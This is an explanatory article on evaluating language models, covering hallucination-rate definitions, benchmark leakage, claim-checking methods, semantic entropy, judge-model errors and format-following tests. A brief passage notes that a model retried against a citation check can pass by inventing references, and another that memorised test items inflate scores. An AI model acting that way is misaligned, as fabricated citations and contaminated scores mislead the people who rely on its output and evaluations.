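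Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% correct and an index of 67. It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to about 12%, so its hallucination rate is about 57% (12/21). The published scores are rounded, so the exact rate could be between 51% and 63%.

The table adds three other models. Figures marked ≈ follow from the published ones.

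| Model | Test version | Correct | Index | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | v1 | 16% | ≈ −6 | ≈ 22% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | v1 | ≈ 46% | 26 | ≈ 20% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | v1 | 57% | 20 | ≈ 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 67% | 43 | ≈ 24% | ≈ 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 67 | ≈ 12% | ≈ 57% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, from 2025, has the lowest hallucination rate in the table but gave more wrong answers than Opus 4.7 or Fable 5.2. It was less inclined to guess when it didn't know an answer, but it knew far fewer answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another. If the rate was 28%, Haiku answered about 24% of all the questions wrongly.

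Haiku was tested on version 1 and Fable 5.2 on version 1.1, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on version 1.1, so Fable 5.2 would probably have made even fewer errors on version 1. The comparison between Haiku and Opus 4.7 is more reliable because both were tested on version 1, but they differ by only about two points.

All these questions are hard by design, so answering 37% of them wrong does not mean that GPT-5.5 gets 37% of everyday questions wrong.

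### Wrong answers as a share of what

GPT-5.5 has a hallucination rate of 86%, which means that when it did not have the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one. The rate is not the share of all its answers that were false, since the model answered more than half of the questions correctly.

Results from different tests can differ simply because the tests divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. Bang and colleagues divide it by the number of questions the model answered, Jackson and colleagues by the number it did not answer correctly, and others by the total number of questions. The table applies the three methods to the PreciseWikiQA results.

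| Model | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered | Wrong, of responses that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 45% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 12% | 27% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 48% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 85% | 84% |

Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest rate in the first and last columns but the second highest in the middle column. GPT-4o has the highest rate in the last column and the second lowest in the middle column. A company could truthfully advertise a hallucination rate of 9% for Llama-3.1-8B while a competitor truthfully reported 48%.

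The first column suits someone who plans to ask many questions and wants to estimate how many false statements to expect. The middle column is the most useful for someone who already has an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. The last column is for a developer who wants to know whether the model will answer "I don't know".

That last rate can go up when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' definition is 20/50, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it has 70 correct answers, the same 20 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, and its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%.

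The rate can also look excellent for a model that knows very little. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with one billion parameters. Such a small model probably failed to answer most of the questions correctly, but it abstained or gave a partial answer in 99% of those cases. On version 1.1, two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates, at 4%, but the next is LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, at 8%.

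A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that its index, also zero, would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested, most of which had a negative index. They consider such a model a rare case, since the most cautious of the 36 still attempted 42% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis uses these results in its general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. The program that prints "I don't know" would earn the full 5% and none of the 10%. The split is sensible because a model that does well on only one part loses points on the other.

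### Leaked questions, wrong answer keys and new versions

Bang and colleagues found that the questions in TruthfulQA, a popular test of common misconceptions, had leaked into training data and that some of the reference answers were wrong. A model that has memorised such a test may gain points by repeating an error in the answer key.

Automatically generated answer keys can be wrong. When Bang and colleagues checked a sample of their own reference answers, 97.2% were correct. If the rest of the set is similar, a perfect model would disagree with the key on nearly 3% of the questions. Their judge model also made errors, assessing correctness accurately in 95.6% of cases. These errors hardly affect GPT-4o's hallucination rate of 45%, but if a model had a rate of 4% on such a test, most of its apparent hallucinations could be marking errors.

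Artificial Analysis published 600 of its first 6,000 questions for developers to use. Leakage of these questions could have raised later scores on version 1, but it cannot explain most of the improvement. The highest accuracy rose from 39% to 67% between November 2025 and September 2026, and memorising all 600 questions could have added at most ten percentage points. The highest index rose from 4.8 to 44 over the same period. Memorisation could have added at most 20 points to the index, because turning a wrong answer into a correct one changes it twice as much as it changes accuracy.

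Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 published questions and those that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. It warns against comparing scores across the two versions. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy was 67% on the earlier version and Fable 5.2's was 79% on version 1.1, so the difference reflects changes in both the model and the test. Since most models score lower on version 1.1, the model probably improved by more than 12 points.

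The new version also has a published part and a private part. When it came out, the average score of 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the two, so a future model that does much better on the published questions has probably seen them.

Changing the judge model can alter scores even when the questions stay the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judge model for AA-Omniscience and two other tests. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, although one gained 2.7. Because the index combines several tests, these changes do not show how much the AA-Omniscience scores moved. A record of a score should therefore include the date, the judge model and the version of the test.

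### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

A published rate can change within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's September 3, 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Copies saved between 2:23 and 3:11 p.m. listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from 5:20 p.m. listed 2% and 9.4%. By the following evening, OpenAI had restored the original figures.

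The Next Web (2026) reported a fall from 12.2% to 4.2%. At 5:20 p.m., the announcement showed a fall from 9.4% to 2%. Astra does better than Sol in both versions, by 8 and 7.4 percentage points, but the relative reduction is about two-thirds in the first and nearly four-fifths in the second.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the saved copy of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made the changes to give its best estimate of how the available model performs. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, also considered late changes normal, but wanted companies to state what had changed in the test. A variation of a few points is large, though, compared with a rate of 4.2%.

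Astra's 4.2% is also not comparable with the 4% that the Gemini 4 models achieved on AA-Omniscience, because OpenAI used an internal test with different questions. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% could be due to chance. In a test with 10,000 questions, it would be 220 answers, which would be hard to attribute to chance, but in a test with 100 questions, the difference between 4% and 2% is only two answers.

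## Checking long answers and repeated answers

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain an invented date, so a single mark of "correct" or "wrong" is not very informative. Evaluators split the answer into claims and check each one against evidence. If they have no evidence, they can run the same prompt several times and see whether the answers agree. This method catches invented claims that change from one answer to the next, but it misses errors that recur.

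### From an answer to a list of claims

Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked about 30 models for a biography of Martin Monperrus, which is to say of himself, and marked the errors. He is a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm and not widely known. The passage below is made up, but both of its errors come from biographies that models wrote for him:

"Martin Monperrus is a brilliant software researcher. He received his PhD from the University of Rennes 1 in 2007, and he enjoys photography."

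An evaluator, or more often a language model, first splits this answer into claims. The statement about the PhD becomes two claims, because the university can be right while the year is wrong. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "he" becomes "Martin Monperrus", which also gives a search for evidence a name to look for. "Brilliant" is an opinion, so the evaluator drops it. The evaluator then checks each remaining claim against evidence and marks it.

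| Claim | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Monperrus is a software researcher. | supported | His publications are about software. |
| Martin Monperrus received his PhD from the University of Rennes 1. | supported | This is where he received it. |
| Martin Monperrus received his PhD in 2007. | contradicted | He received it in 2008. |
| Martin Monperrus enjoys photography. | unverifiable | Public sources on a researcher rarely cover hobbies. |

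Monperrus knows that the last claim is false, but an outside evaluator would probably find no evidence for or against it, as with many extrinsic hallucinations. An evaluator who leaves unverifiable claims out of the score may therefore miss the inventions the check is meant to find. It is safer to count these claims as unsupported and report them separately from contradicted ones.

### Claim-checking methods since 2023

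Sewon Min and colleagues established this approach in *FActScore* (2023). They asked models for biographies, split these into short statements they called atomic facts, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT's share was 58%. They also built an automatic version, whose scores differed from those of human checkers by less than two percentage points. This agreement on a model's average score doesn't show that the automatic version judges each claim correctly, because the average would still be exactly right if it wrongly accepted ten claims and wrongly rejected ten others.

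Later methods changed individual steps. SAFE, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with web searches. Its ratings matched those of paid human annotators for 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims, and DnDScore studies how best to split claims and make them understandable on their own.

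In 2025, Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson proposed Claimify, a method that extracts a claim only if it is confident that it has understood the sentence. Others worked on speed. According to *ElementCheck*, FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the checking model is already confident. It also reads longer passages of evidence, because search result snippets often leave out information the checker needs. Skipping searches saves money but is risky, because the checking model can be confident about the same false statement as the model it is checking.

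VeriFastScore trains one small model to extract and verify claims in a single step. It runs more than six times as fast as VeriScore, and its scores for individual answers correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80. This comparison uses VeriScore's output as the standard, so any mistakes VeriScore makes count as correct.

Splitting text into claims now seems fairly reliable. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one claim misstated the response, and 13 (3.2%) did not make sense without the surrounding text. Finding evidence and judging it are harder. SAFE's 72% agreement with annotators is probably the most worrying of these figures, even if some of the disagreements were the annotators' mistakes.

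### How LongWiki checks an answer

*HalluLens*, the source of the short Wikipedia questions and invented names in the previous section, also includes LongWiki, a test of long answers. Bang and colleagues generate 250 prompts from Wikipedia sections, such as "Describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion." They leave out the more obscure half of the topics, because models might decline to write about them, and discard prompts that a model can answer in fewer than four sentences.

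After setting aside refusals, a large model splits each answer into claims using VeriScore's instructions. A search program picks out names in the prompt, finds Wikipedia pages with those names in their titles and cuts the pages into passages of 256 tokens. It selects the five passages that best match each claim, and the large model checks whether they support the claim. Bang and colleagues don't search the wider internet because it might contain facts newer than the training data.

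One of their own examples shows how splitting an answer into claims can lose information. The answer says that the flag of the Japanese Empress is square and has a similar chrysanthemum design to another flag, "but it is smaller and placed on a white background". The three extracted claims cover the chrysanthemum, the white background and the square shape, but not the design's smaller size. If that detail were false, the answer could still get a perfect score.

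### Precision, recall and the short, cautious answer

If an answer contains N checkable claims and the evidence supports S of them, its precision is S/N. A recall measure compares S with K, the number of supported claims the evaluator expects from a full answer. F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low.

precision = S/N

recall@K = S/K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

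Suppose an evaluator expects 20 supported claims about the cyclone. One answer makes 20 claims, 16 of them supported. Another makes only the four safest claims, and a third makes 20 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall@20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Short and cautious | 4 | 4 | 100% | 20% | 33% |
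| Padded | 40 | 20 | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The cautious answer has the highest precision, although it may say little more than that there was a cyclone and it did some damage. The padded answer has the highest recall. The full answer has the highest F1, but F1 also ranks an answer with 20 unsupported claims well above one with none, which is hard to accept if readers will act on the answer.

Penalizing each unsupported claim avoids this. If each supported claim adds one point and each unsupported claim subtracts one, the full answer scores 12, the cautious one 4 and the padded one 0. If each unsupported claim subtracts three points instead, the full and cautious answers tie at 4 and the padded one scores −40.

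Recall@K is also limited by the somewhat arbitrary choice of K. Bang and colleagues use 32, which would cut the full answer's recall to 50%. And because Recall@K gives every claim equal weight, an answer could reach full recall without stating how many people died.

The LongWiki results for four models from 2024 show why it helps to report precision and recall as well as F1.

| Model | Precision | Recall@32 | F1@32 |
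|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 84.9% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65.2% | 59.0% | 58.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57.0% | 65.0% | 58.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 38.1% | 66.9% | 47.8% |

Haiku and Sonnet had the same F1, but about 35% of Haiku's claims lacked support, compared with 43% of Sonnet's. Haiku is the better choice for someone who cannot check the answers, but an editor who checks everything might prefer Sonnet's extra material.

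The models also declined long questions far less often than short ones. Llama-3.1-405B declined 57% of the short questions and 9% of the long ones. The long questions covered easier topics, which must explain part of the difference. But a long answer also lets a model write about what it knows and fill in the rest, so a low refusal rate here doesn't show that the model knows the topic.

Simply counting errors, as Monperrus did, has the same weakness as precision. The shortest biography he received, from GPT-5-nano, had no errors. The longest, from gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long and had at least ten. Another model avoided errors without writing a biography, by replying that there was no widely recognised figure of that name, which Monperrus accepts as true.

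### Comparing three runs

Sometimes there is no reference to check claims against, or nobody has time to search one. Ronanki and colleagues suggest a "best of three" strategy for such cases. The user gives the model the same prompt in three separate conversations and compares what the answers mean. If one differs substantially from the other two, it may be a hallucination. The conversations have to be separate because the model may repeat an earlier answer if it is in the same conversation.

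When a well-written prompt produces a bad output, this check is meant to help the user tell whether the prompt is at fault after all or the model went wrong in that one run. The paper reports no test of the strategy.

The rule works best when a model knows the answer but occasionally gets it wrong. It needs an addition for facts that a model does not know at all: if no two answers agree, the user should trust none of them. For example, if a model picks a stranger's birthday at random from 365 dates, three runs produce three different dates more than 99% of the time, so there is no outlier. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, described earlier, applies the same principle to two runs.

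Long answers are harder to compare because two accurate biographies of the same person can cover different parts of their life. A better method is to look for each claim from one answer in the others. A claim is suspicious if another answer contradicts it. If another answer only omits it, the claim may still be correct, so the user can ask about it directly in a new conversation.

### Semantic entropy

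Three runs give only a rough idea of how much a model's answers vary. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues measured this variation with semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If it is calculated over the exact wording of the answers, "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different, and a model that knows the answer can look unsure. Semantic entropy is calculated over groups of answers that have the same meaning.

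The method samples several answers to one question, say ten. A language model compares them in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If P(c) is the probability of group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

where the sum runs over all the groups. P(c) is the total probability that the model gives to the answers in the group. If those probabilities are not available, it is simply the group's share of the sampled answers.

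Suppose ten answers to a question about where somebody studied fall into three groups: five mean Rennes, three mean Lille and two mean Bordeaux. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

The semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant Rennes and 2.30 (ln 10) if they named ten different cities. The evaluator chooses a threshold and treats answers as unreliable when their entropy is above it.

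Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 50%. Semantic entropy averaged 79%, compared with 69% for entropy over exact wordings, but it still put about one pair in five in the wrong order.

They adapted the method to biographies by splitting them into claims, writing questions that each claim would answer, and having the model answer every question several times. This works only if each claim makes sense on its own. A claim such as "He moved there in 2011" produces a question that nobody can answer, so the 13 unclear claims in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* would matter more here than their small number suggests.

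Later work has tackled two weaknesses. One is the amount of computation needed to sample ten answers and compare them all. Jannik Kossen, who also worked on the *Nature* paper, and colleagues trained small classifiers, called semantic entropy probes, to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal state during a single run.

The other weakness of semantic entropy is that it is zero whenever all the answers agree, even if the model has weak grounds for them. In its review of earlier work, *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) describes Semantic Energy (2025), which addresses this by using the model's scores for each token before the software converts them into probabilities. The conversion keeps the differences between scores but loses their overall level, which can vary between answers that look equally certain. A falsehood that a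 model has learned thoroughly may still score well on this measure too.

### When the wrong answer is the stable one

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change from run to run for no good reason. It was not meant to detect falsehoods that a model has learned.

If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, three independent runs all agree on it in 51% of cases (0.8³), and at least two agree on it in 90%. In the 38% of cases where exactly two agree on it, the outlier rule flags the third answer, which may be the only correct one. Semantic entropy has the same problem. If eight of ten answers are identical and wrong and the other two share another meaning, the entropy is 0.50, half the value for the student in Rennes, where the most common answer could well be right.

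More runs don't help. As their number grows, the majority settles ever more firmly on the wrong answer.

Asking different models is better, but their errors are not independent either, because they learn from much of the same text. In answers to Monperrus, three models from two companies dated his PhD to 2007 and two others dated it to 2009, so at least one group agreed on a wrong year. Agreement between models is a better sign for citations, as discussed earlier, because models are unlikely to invent the same combination of author, title, journal and year by chance, whereas the year of a PhD has only a handful of plausible values.

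Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* provides evidence from ordinary use. The British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and to different wordings of a question.

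Many of the answers were reliable, and only "a handful of cases" showed clear failures of consistency. In one, a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Full Fact also found recurring errors that repeating a question may not reveal, because a chatbot can make the same mistake every day for ten weeks. Chatbots presented outdated figures as current and described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. When an answer changes during that period, the rules may have changed too, so the evaluator has to check the date before calling the answer inconsistent.

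Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 24, 2026) tests consistency with easier questions. The team wrote 544 prompts that most people could answer, arranged in families of four closely related ones. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. They ran the prompts repeatedly on 18 models.

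*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and succeeded at least once in every family of related prompts. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if a model was consistently right across its prompts and repeated runs. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

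Repetition alone explains part of the fall, since a model that gets 97% of answers right, with independent errors, has only an 89% chance of getting four in a row right (0.97⁴). Kelly and colleagues also widened the gap by keeping an initial prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts. Because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, the test does not mainly measure invented facts.

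A model's success on one run does not guarantee success on the next, even when the task is within its abilities. A majority vote over several runs should help if the errors vary from run to run, but it won't help if the model makes the same error every time, such as miscounting the same mugs.

### Scoring trust token by token

In November 2026, Ermilova and colleagues proposed a way to estimate from a single run whether an answer is correct. They compare the model being examined, the student, with a much larger model, the expert. For medical questions, the students had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and the expert had 120 billion.

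The expert first answers thousands of questions. A student's token counts as correct if the expert's answer has the same token in the same position. For each token that occurs at least 1,000 times, a program takes the student's internal values from when the student wrote the token and finds the combination that best separates matches from mismatches. This produces a calibrator, which can estimate without the expert how likely a new token is to match.

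To judge a whole answer, the method combines the calibrator's estimates with the student's highest token probability and entropy at each step. It summarizes them in 15 numbers, such as averages and standard deviations. A classifier trained on labeled answers uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

Ermilova and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers that the classifier identifies as right and the share of wrong answers that it identifies as wrong. Guessing gives 50%. On medical questions, the simpler of their two classifiers scored between 66% and 84%, depending on the student. That was 2 to 10.5 percentage points better than the best single conventional measure for the same student. Some of this gain may come from combining 15 numbers instead of using one, so the comparison slightly favours the classifier.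 The results on mathematics were mixed.

The method also performed poorly when the data changed. When the classifier was trained on one batch of mathematics problems and tested on another, its balanced accuracy fell to between 50% and 52%, barely better than chance. Ermilova and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the batches. By one set of labels, 29% of the student's solutions were correct in the first batch and 72% in the second. But people who use such a score in practice will not know the share of correct answers in advance.

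For invented facts, there are two more reasons for caution. First, Ermilova and colleagues stress that matching an expert's tokens is different from being right. Their definition counts a correct answer in different words as mostly wrong, and counts a student as right when it shares the expert's error. Second, the calibrator covers few of the different tokens in the data, 851 of 38,926 for the medical model MedGemma. These are the common ones, which make up a large part of any text, but unusual names and numbers often consist of rare tokens. The calibrator may therefore help least where a model is most likely to invent something.

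The score could still help decide which answers a person should check first. Ermilova and colleagues describe the medical results as a signal for routing answers, not as clinical validation.

### What judge models get wrong

Most of these methods rely on a judge model to mark claims, group answers by meaning or label training examples. Monperrus tested five judge models on an easy version of this task. Each received a biography and a list of all the false statements he had found across the models, and had to identify those that appeared in the biography. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that were right, and recall is the share of the listed errors in the biography that it found.

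| Judge model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 34% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 88% | 93% |

About a third of GPT-5.2's flags were false alarms, even though it was given the answers. Gemini 3 Pro did much better but missed one in eight of the listed errors. It had also made four errors in its own biography of Monperrus, including the PhD in 2007. Matching a text against a list is evidently a different skill from recalling facts, and Monperrus notes that such judges cannot find an error that isn't on the list. The test covers one man's biography, so the figures may not apply to other subjects.

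Two judges can also disagree because they apply different standards. Ermilova and colleagues had two judge models label the same 6,845 mathematics solutions. One compared them with expert solutions and accepted 94%. The other had no expert solutions, followed a procedure designed to find faulty steps, and accepted 50%. A solution can reach the right result through a wrong step, so some of this gap comes from the different standards rather than from judging errors.

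Models cannot be relied on to check their own answers. Ermilova and colleagues found no correlation between models' assessments of their answers and correctness on the medical questions, although earlier papers had found one.

How accurately a model judges claims depends heavily on the evidence it receives. In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models assessed claims with and without summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The best set-up reached an F1 of 0.90, averaged over the possible verdicts, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. But a fact-checker's summary often includes the verdict, so this result is closer to a best case than to what a judge can do with ordinary search results.

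Good evidence online does not always improve a chatbot's answer. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims in circulation, and the chatbots gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on those subjects.

As with short questions, even an accurate judge can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, of which 95 are true, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. It is right about 94% of the claims overall. On average it flags nine claims as false, of which five are true, and misses one false claim. The answer's measured precision is 91% instead of 95%.

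As models improve, a larger share of the claims the judge flags will be false alarms. Evaluators should therefore have people check a random sample of the claims the judge accepted as well as the ones it flagged, and report the judge's error rates for true and false claims separately.

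## Scoring format and relevance and combining them with accuracy

A program can check much of an output's format, such as its length or whether it is valid JSON, but judging relevance requires a person or a judge model. Combining format, relevance and accuracy into a single score makes outputs easy to rank, but good formatting can then offset false statements. When errors have serious consequences, it is safer to set a minimum for accuracy and report all three scores separately.

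### Format rules that a program can check

A program can check some of the format rules in the law firm's specification for summaries of judgments. It can count the 150 words and confirm that a paragraph number follows every sentence. A reader has to judge whether the text is "plain prose", because a program can't reliably tell.

Most current tests of checkable rules build on IFEval (Zhou et al., 2023). It has about 500 prompts with one to three instructions each, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). There are 25 types of instruction, such as writing exactly four paragraphs or including the word "delicious" at least three times.

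Testers usually report four IFEval scores, which *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages into one. Two count single instructions and two count whole prompts. If a response follows two of three instructions, it gets two-thirds of the credit when testers count instructions and none when they count prompts. Each pair has a strict version and a loose version, which allows extras such as an introductory line.

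The best models now score close to 100% on IFEval, partly because they have learned its particular rules. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, introduced IFBench, a similar test with 58 new types of rule, and most models did much worse on it. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, ranked Grok 4.20 first in May with 82.9%. The highest score has hardly changed since, and Grok 4.3 now leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%. In Ai2's list, three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them, Opus 4.7, ranked near the top for general ability. A developer who needs an exact layout therefore can't rely on a general ranking to choose a model.

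Following several rules at once is much harder. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread one to three rules over conversations of four to ten turns and checked whether the final response obeyed all of them. It included only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, weren't tested, so current models may do better.

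Most models' pass rates with three rules were about a third of their pass rates with one, while the length of the conversation had no detectable effect. Models also struggle with nested rules, such as a rule for one item within a section that has its own rules. In *IFHierBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 obeyed every rule in 35.3% of prompts with three levels of nesting, Claude Opus 4.6 in 22.7%, and each of the other five models in 6% or less.

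### Automatic assertions

Developers can run the same kind of check on every output of a finished product by using assertions, which are tests that an output must pass. If an output fails, the software can prompt the model again. For *PROMPTEVALS*, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected 2,087 prompt templates shared by developers and used GPT-4o to write 12,623 criteria for these templates.

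One template asks for at most five highlights from a financial table in a professional tone. Vir and colleagues consider the limit of five a good criterion because the prompt states it and a program can count the highlights. They also accept the professional tone, which a judge model could assess. They reject "specific and not overly broad" because it is too vague to measure, and they reject correct spelling because it is not specific to the task. Leaving out spelling suits a collection of task-specific criteria, but a company that publishes the output would still want to check it.

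An overly strict format check can largely determine a score. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which tests how models handle preferences that don't settle what to do, accepts only a JSON object with no text around it. Gemini gave a valid first response in 39 of 540 tasks, and the other 501 tasks ended there. Its final completion rate of 1.1% is therefore very weak evidence of how well it would have handled the preferences. An evaluator should report how many outputs failed on format alone, and perhaps score them again with a less strict program.

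Retrying also has a risk when an assertion requires a reference after each sentence, because a model can pass on the second attempt by inventing the missing references.

### Whether a strict format lowers accuracy

A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, in which the software picks each token only from those that fit the format. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on five models. Reasoning generally got worse as the format became stricter. Classification stayed about as good and sometimes improved, for example when a model had to choose from 49 diseases. The format probably helped by ruling out invalid options.

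Some of the damage came from the order of the fields. On one task, all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model generated its answer before any reasoning.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, a company that builds tools for structured output, that the prompts for free and structured answers differed and that one of the JSON prompts never mentioned JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with an enforced format on all three reasoning tasks (78% against 77%, 77% against 73% and 44% against 41%). The 77% against 73% result comes from 150 questions, so the difference is about six answers. The prompts for both of those runs asked for JSON, so the comparison shows the effect of enforcing the format but not of requesting it.

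Kurt also scored one set of recorded answers using three methods of extracting the result. Accuracy was 35% with a rigid search pattern, 57% with a language model and 61% with more flexible patterns. Many apparent reasoning errors were therefore correct answers in an unexpected layout. dylancastillo.co's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) found Kurt's criticism compelling but still concluded that structured output can reduce performance.

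*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from that of enforcing it. Six open models averaged 61.5% on science, mathematics and logic when they could answer freely. Their average fell to 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and to 55.7% when the software also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Three of four commercial models lost little or nothing when the prompt only requested a format.

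Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used harder problems and a more demanding format, and found losses in commercial models too.

| Model | Task | Free answer | With format | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | school mathematics | 94.6% | 87.0% | Tam and colleagues |
| Six open models | science, mathematics, logic | 61.5% | 57.3% | Lee and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | science, mathematics, logic | 78.6% | ≈ 79.8% | Lee and colleagues |
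| Claude Haiku 4.5 | hard mathematics | 88.7% | 52.5% | Fan |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | hard mathematics | 89.3% | 88.7% | Fan |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | competition mathematics | 96.2% | 91.0% | Fan |

The two results for Haiku, which seem to conflict, came from very different formats. Lee and colleagues' format for mathematics had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's 1,774-character instructions also required a restatement of the problem, the known values, the approach and a check of each step, and Haiku often reached its output length limit before finishing. When Fan asked for the same points in ordinary prose, Haiku got 80.7% right. The drop for Opus was seven of 133 problems, which is weak evidence on its own.

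Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcing a format can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt and the model's reasoning must be the same with and without enforcement, and the format must allow the correct answer. Removing invalid tokens then raises the probability of the correct answer:

P(correct, enforced) = P(correct)/Z

Z is the product of the allowed tokens' total probabilities at each step towards the correct answer, so it is at most 1. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 and only one step gives probability to invalid tokens, a tenth of its total, Z is 0.9 and the answer's probability rises to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The proof is consistent with the findings of Lee and colleagues and of Fan, because it keeps the reasoning fixed, whereas many of the losses they reported arose when a model had to reason inside the format.

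The remedy is to let the model work out its answer in ordinary text and convert it to the required format afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with one-step formatting and lowered it in two. Fan found that it recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a method that does both steps in a single run, using 5 to 20 extra tokens. Very small models need particular care because they may put a wrong answer into a valid format (*The Constraint Tax*, 2026).

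Format can also affect how varied answers are. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked open questions such as "Name a tree", which models overwhelmingly answer with "oak". Asking for answers in a data format made them slightly more alike on average, though only six of the 44 models changed noticeably.

### Rubrics for relevance

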